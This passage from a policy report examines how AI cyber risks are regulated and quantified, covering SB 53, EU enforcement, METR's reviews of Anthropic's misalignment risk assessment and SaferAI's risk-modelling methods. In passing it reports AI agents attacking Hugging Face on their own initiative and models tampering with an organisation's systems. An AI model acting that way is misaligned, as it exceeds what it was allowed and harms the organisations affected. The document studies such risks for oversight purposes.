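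SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights. Early notice matters because it could give defenders time to act before a thief attacks anyone.

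SB 53 also applies to development to some extent. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary from China, notes that the law counts the computing power used for retraining when determining which models are covered, but its main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

| Framework | Theft | Software flaws | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Separate security duties, with an exemption | Part of the model's surroundings | Attackers in scenarios and the Security Goal; models' tendencies listed as propensities |
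| Company thresholds | Security rises with capability | Mainly as targets in tests | Mostly human misuse, with separate work on misalignment |
| Shanghai framework | No dimension of its own | Part of the environment | Threat source, human or AI |
| NIST AI 800-1 | One of seven objectives | Little attention | Deliberate misuse only |
| SB 53 | Protection of unreleased weights; reporting only after injury or death | No specific duty | Cyberattacks count only without meaningful human oversight |

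Flaws in other people's software receive the least attention in the table. This is understandable, since an AI developer cannot patch a hospital's computers. The developer can still account for these flaws, for instance by delaying a release until defenders have had time to use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Which source does a conclusion rest on?

Two companies can report "low" risk for different reasons. One company's model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, a conclusion that fails when the company builds a better one. The other's may be strong enough but well guarded, in which case the conclusion fails if someone steals the model.

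Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how much such reasons matter. It covers three threat models, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks by human criminals are not among them. The section on misalignment supports its conclusion with several claims, which correspond to different sources of risk:

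- Capability: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- Propensity: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
- Safeguards: if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.
- Human intent: there is little risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model.

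Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

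In a fault tree, a catastrophe of this kind would need a capable model, a harmful tendency and a failure of safeguards. Anthropic's report gives reasons to think that each is unlikely. METR's reviewers were prepared to rely mostly on the argument that the model isn't capable enough. Their agreement will therefore hold for less time than Anthropic's own argument would suggest, because the company is working to make its models more capable.

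Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used much more non-public data than the first review and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings can both be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if a company and its reviewers cannot agree whether a model has crossed a threshold, capabilities are harder to measure than the case for capability tiers assumes.

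Incidents can also change an assessment. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating for harms such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents. The incidents provided evidence about what the models tend to do and how well the company had contained them, which a test of capability alone would not have provided.

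### Enforcement in the EU

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit.

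The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, according to 虎嗅网. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and came weeks after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the EU was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

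On 11 September a Commission spokesman went further and said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model.

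Recalling a model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded or stolen. The Commission's powers are useful against such copies only before they are made, while the developer can still improve its security or decide not to publish the weights.

The Act may also fail to cover some unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网 argues that this could exclude the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The Code's signatories, however, agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is voluntary and based on the Act, so a company could contest whether the Commission can enforce that commitment for a model that never reaches the market.

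Measure 1.1 also requires each signatory to estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may base it on joint forecasts. Joint forecasts would make it harder for one company to assume conveniently slow progress, though companies with similar interests could overlook the same things. Because the tiers are based on capabilities, the forecasts need not cover how soon someone might steal a model or how quickly hospitals will patch their software.

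Monitoring after release could supply some of the missing information, and the Code asks companies to use it for their forecasts as well. At the fourth meeting of their joint taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office and the signatories discussed how evidence from monitoring a model's real-world use and behaviour could support assessments of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For cyber offence, that evidence could include how often customers attempt attacks and which flaws they try to exploit.

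## Can the size of a combined risk be estimated?

Researchers can roughly estimate the size of some combined risks, but the estimates depend heavily on who makes them. In the most detailed attempt so far, human experts and a language model both estimated how much AI adds to the damage from one kind of ransomware attack. Their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

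The method behind this attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, then discard combinations that are unrealistic or nearly identical. In one scenario, about ten criminals break into a small company through a flaw in its website, copy and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom.
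2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate a baseline, the yearly damage if attackers had no useful AI. The evidence comes from police and government reports, security companies and past cases.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as tasks from a benchmark (a standard test).
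5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible yearly damage.

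Because the factors multiply, a 20 percent rise in each of the four more than doubles the damage (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

An attack usually takes several steps and fails if any step fails, so small improvements at each step can add up to a much higher chance of success. If each of ten steps works 80 percent of the time, about 11 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 85 percent, about 20 percent succeed.

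Each round of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes nothing. Their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, which average 8.5. Mixing their answers factor by factor would give an average of only about 5.1, even though neither expert believes in a mixture.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

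*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine scenarios. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi exercise, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert had to make two rounds of estimates for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. This took so much work that the experts covered only one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company.

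For all nine scenarios, the team also prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best models solved about 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5 percent of the tasks in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The second was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task.

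| Scenario | Attackers, on RAND's scale | Estimated risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails and altered invoices | OC1 | Above the baseline, with the largest rise |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Above |
| Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Above |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | OC3 | Above |
| Ransomware against a small company | OC3 | Above |
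| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | Below |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | OC4 | Above |
| Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | OC4 | Above |
| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | OC5 | Below |

The estimates rose significantly again with the hypothetical stronger model. No single factor dominated, and the most important factor in one scenario often mattered little in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The language model's rationale was that criminals who attacked more often would run short of equipment and attract the police. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI.

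The study looked for signs that AI would let criminals attack larger and better-defended victims. It found little sign of this for ransomware, where the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. For electricity suppliers, stronger AI drew relatively more attackers to large suppliers, although successful attacks increased more against small ones.

### Why did two of the estimates fall?

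The language model predicted that 2025 AI tools would hinder some skilled attackers, for example by misleading them. But part of the fall in the two scenarios probably comes from how the model expressed uncertainty.

For quantities such as ransom payments, the team used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $100,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $1 million. The average is about $242,000. If the language model then raises the most likely figure to $120,000 but narrows the range to between $80,000 and $200,000, the average falls to about $127,000, and the estimated risk almost halves even though the most likely ransom has risen.

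The team noticed that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

For the ransomware attack on a small company, the language model's estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6 percent of the human experts' estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the experts'. Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70 percent lower, their product is 97 percent lower.

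The human experts were also very uncertain. A small number of very damaging outcomes raised their average estimate of total risk above the middle half of the simulated results. Their ranges were wider for more capable AI.

Experts can misjudge their own uncertainty too. Someone who disagrees with most of the group has reason to give a wider range. The correlation between how far an expert's estimate was from the group's and how wide their range was averaged 0.38, but for individual experts it varied from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. The group as a whole could also be wrong.

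Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, and Cybench is most likely too easy for them now. Leading models' scores on it had already risen from 12.5 percent in May 2024 to about 20 percent in early 2025 and at least 55 percent that autumn. BountyBench left more room for improvement, but by late 2026 Claude Mythos models had found thousands of confirmed flaws in real software, and OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face.

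The study's "state of the art" results are therefore out of date, and they probably understate how much AI now adds to the risk unless defences have improved just as fast. The results for a model that solves every task may be closer to the present, but the human experts were least sure of these. Once a model solves every task, further progress no longer changes its score or the estimated risk, so the method needs harder tests to stay useful.

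### Thresholds and broad bands

Murray and colleagues estimate damage and leave it to others to decide how much is too much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from that decision. It proposes a Bayesian network that outputs probabilities, for example that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. A company or regulator could agree in advance to stop a release if the probability of an intolerable risk passed a certain limit.

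Most companies' thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", but a few have used numbers. The AI developer Magic set one part of its threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would spend on finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework used a doubling of productivity in important hacking tasks, but the company later removed that figure.

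Analysts can update a Bayesian network's estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose the network gives a 10 percent chance that a model's risk is intolerable. Testers then get a worrying result that they would expect from 60 percent of models with intolerable risk and 20 percent of the others. The new probability is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25 percent. If the agreed limit was 20 percent, the company would now have to stop.

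Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing. Their variables include access to AI models, how convincing the messages are and how well countermeasures work. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54 percent of messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts, and 12 percent of traditional phishing messages. The network's probabilities could come from such experiments or from reports by security companies, though these companies may exaggerate threats that help sell their products. Society would still have to decide where "intolerable" begins, because the network cannot determine that.

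In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept less precision in order to cover more kinds of harm. Their framework adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors consider an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each of these in turn at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then look for ways risks from one could amplify risks from another. This makes the framework better suited than a fixed set of scenarios to finding combinations that nobody has modelled.

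Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands that can span a factor of ten, because they rarely have data for an exact figure. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the suggested formula for likelihood is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying broad ranges leaves a lot of uncertainty. If assessors can only place each of the three terms within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest.

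### Where would model theft fit in?

None of SaferAI's nine scenarios includes model theft as a variable. The team assumed that attackers already have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or altered an open-weight model. Better security at an AI developer therefore cannot change the estimates. The team considered adding a factor for access but left it out because attackers could still bypass the safeguards on even the best models.

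The expected damage from an attack depends partly on how likely attackers are to have access to a capable model. Suppose a type of attack causes $10 million of damage a year without AI and $40 million if attackers have unrestricted access to such a model. If the chance that they have access is 50 percent, the expected damage is $25 million a year. If better protection of the weights lowers that chance to 40 percent, the expected damage falls to $22 million. This reduction would be lost if an equally capable open-weight model were available, because attackers could use that instead.

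Theft of a model is also a cyberattack, so analysts could give it its own scenario, with an AI developer as the target. The SaferAI team suggests linking scenarios so that the result of one feeds into the next, such as when a criminal sells stolen login details to a ransomware gang. The estimated chance of a theft could likewise feed into the access factor of every other scenario.

Theft fits more obviously into the other two approaches. In the phishing network, it would change the variable for access to models. Wisakanto and colleagues count unintended access points among a system's affordances, but their likelihood formula has no separate term for access. An assessor would therefore have to account for theft when estimating the chance of misuse.

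### Do the numbers give false precision?

A figure such as "$900 million a year" seems more reliable than the guesses it is based on. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that more detailed models would help. When data are poor, extra detail can create "a false sense of accuracy", because the results become very sensitive to weakly supported assumptions.

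Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let people see where they disagree and whether a prediction was wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, but if an analyst predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses barely change, reviewers know that something in the model needs correcting.

The cyber study supports the first part of this reply. Its separate estimates for each factor show that the human experts and the language model largely agreed about how often each step of an attack works, and disagreed mostly about quantities such as the number of attackers. A one-word rating such as "moderate" would have hidden where they agreed and disagreed.

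People can still misuse published numbers. If a regulator set a limit on estimated damage of $1 billion a year, a company could report $900 million and pass, even if the plausible range ran from $100 million to $10 billion. The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and recommends using them only for comparisons, such as ranking which risks to tackle first. Some comparisons can hold even when the figures contain large errors. For example, two models may give very different estimates of total damage, yet the same one of three safeguards may prevent the most damage in both.

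Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet offer many such guarantees, because they do not fully understand how their models work.

### What the models leave out

A set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the workshop's experts thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. Two of the incidents from 2026 fall outside the nine cyber scenarios. None of the nine involves state hackers stealing money, as the FBI believes they did from Binance, or an AI system attacking on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

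Most models also describe a single moment, in which attackers face fixed defences. The SaferAI team left out defenders' responses because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Analysts could add those responses or update their models more often, but both options take more data and work. The experts had not agreed on which structure, such as a fault tree or a Bayesian network, suits each kind of AI risk, so results from different teams are hard to compare.

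One solution is to use several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Analysts can have more confidence in the results if they agree, and any differences show which assumptions matter most. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the models rely on the same benchmarks or the same few experts. Using language models to make the estimates adds another shared weakness, because the estimates then come from the kind of system being assessed.

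### Can the attacks of autumn 2026 test the models?

In autumn 2026, British, American and Japanese authorities reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The rise fits the cyber study's prediction that AI increases risk in most scenarios, and a fall would have counted against it. But this is a weak test, because many other theories also predicted a rise.

The size of the increase is much harder to test. The study estimates what would happen if all the attackers in a scenario made full use of AI, which probably wasn't true in the autumn. Japan's figures count reported breaches, whereas the study needs numbers of attackers, attempts and successes for each kind of attack. According to the workshop report, catalogues of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, and sources differ widely on the damage from incidents. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, researchers will also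 find it harder to tell what attackers could have done without it.

Rare, very large losses also make estimates hard to check against recorded damage. Suppose ordinary attacks of some type cost $100 million a year, and one attack every 20 years costs $6 billion. The average is $400 million a year, but the recorded damage is only $100 million in 19 years out of 20, so an accurate model would look wrong in most years. The SaferAI team acknowledges that its method handles such losses poorly and suggests that future models estimate them separately.

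Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. They can give two groups of novice hackers the same task, let only one group use an AI system, and compare the difference in their results with the experts' estimates. This would be impractical with elite state hackers. Analysts can also change an uncertain input and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they need better evidence on that input. Otherwise, an error in that input matters less, although the model as a whole may still be wrong.

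### Who should maintain the models?

Some participants in the workshop argued that AI developers should produce at least the basic risk models, and that independent evaluators should be able to check and extend them. The experts warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. They generally favoured updating the risk models whenever important evidence changes, for example when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack appears. To make updates easier, whoever maintains a risk model could list its assumptions and the evidence for each. The list for the cyber study would include its assumption that attackers can easily get around safeguards, since its estimates would be too high if safeguards became reliable.

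The participants also considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of many independent climate models. The panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates. A similar body for AI could also face pressure from developers.

Any such body would need information that companies may be reluctant to share. A detailed risk model can help attackers, and a developer that reveals a danger before fixing it could face lawsuits. The experts suggested giving full details only to trusted technical organisations and protecting those who report risks in good faith. They pointed to US aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because companies had hesitated to give safety data directly to regulators. Some doubted that the field has enough resources to keep its models up to date,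 even with better information.
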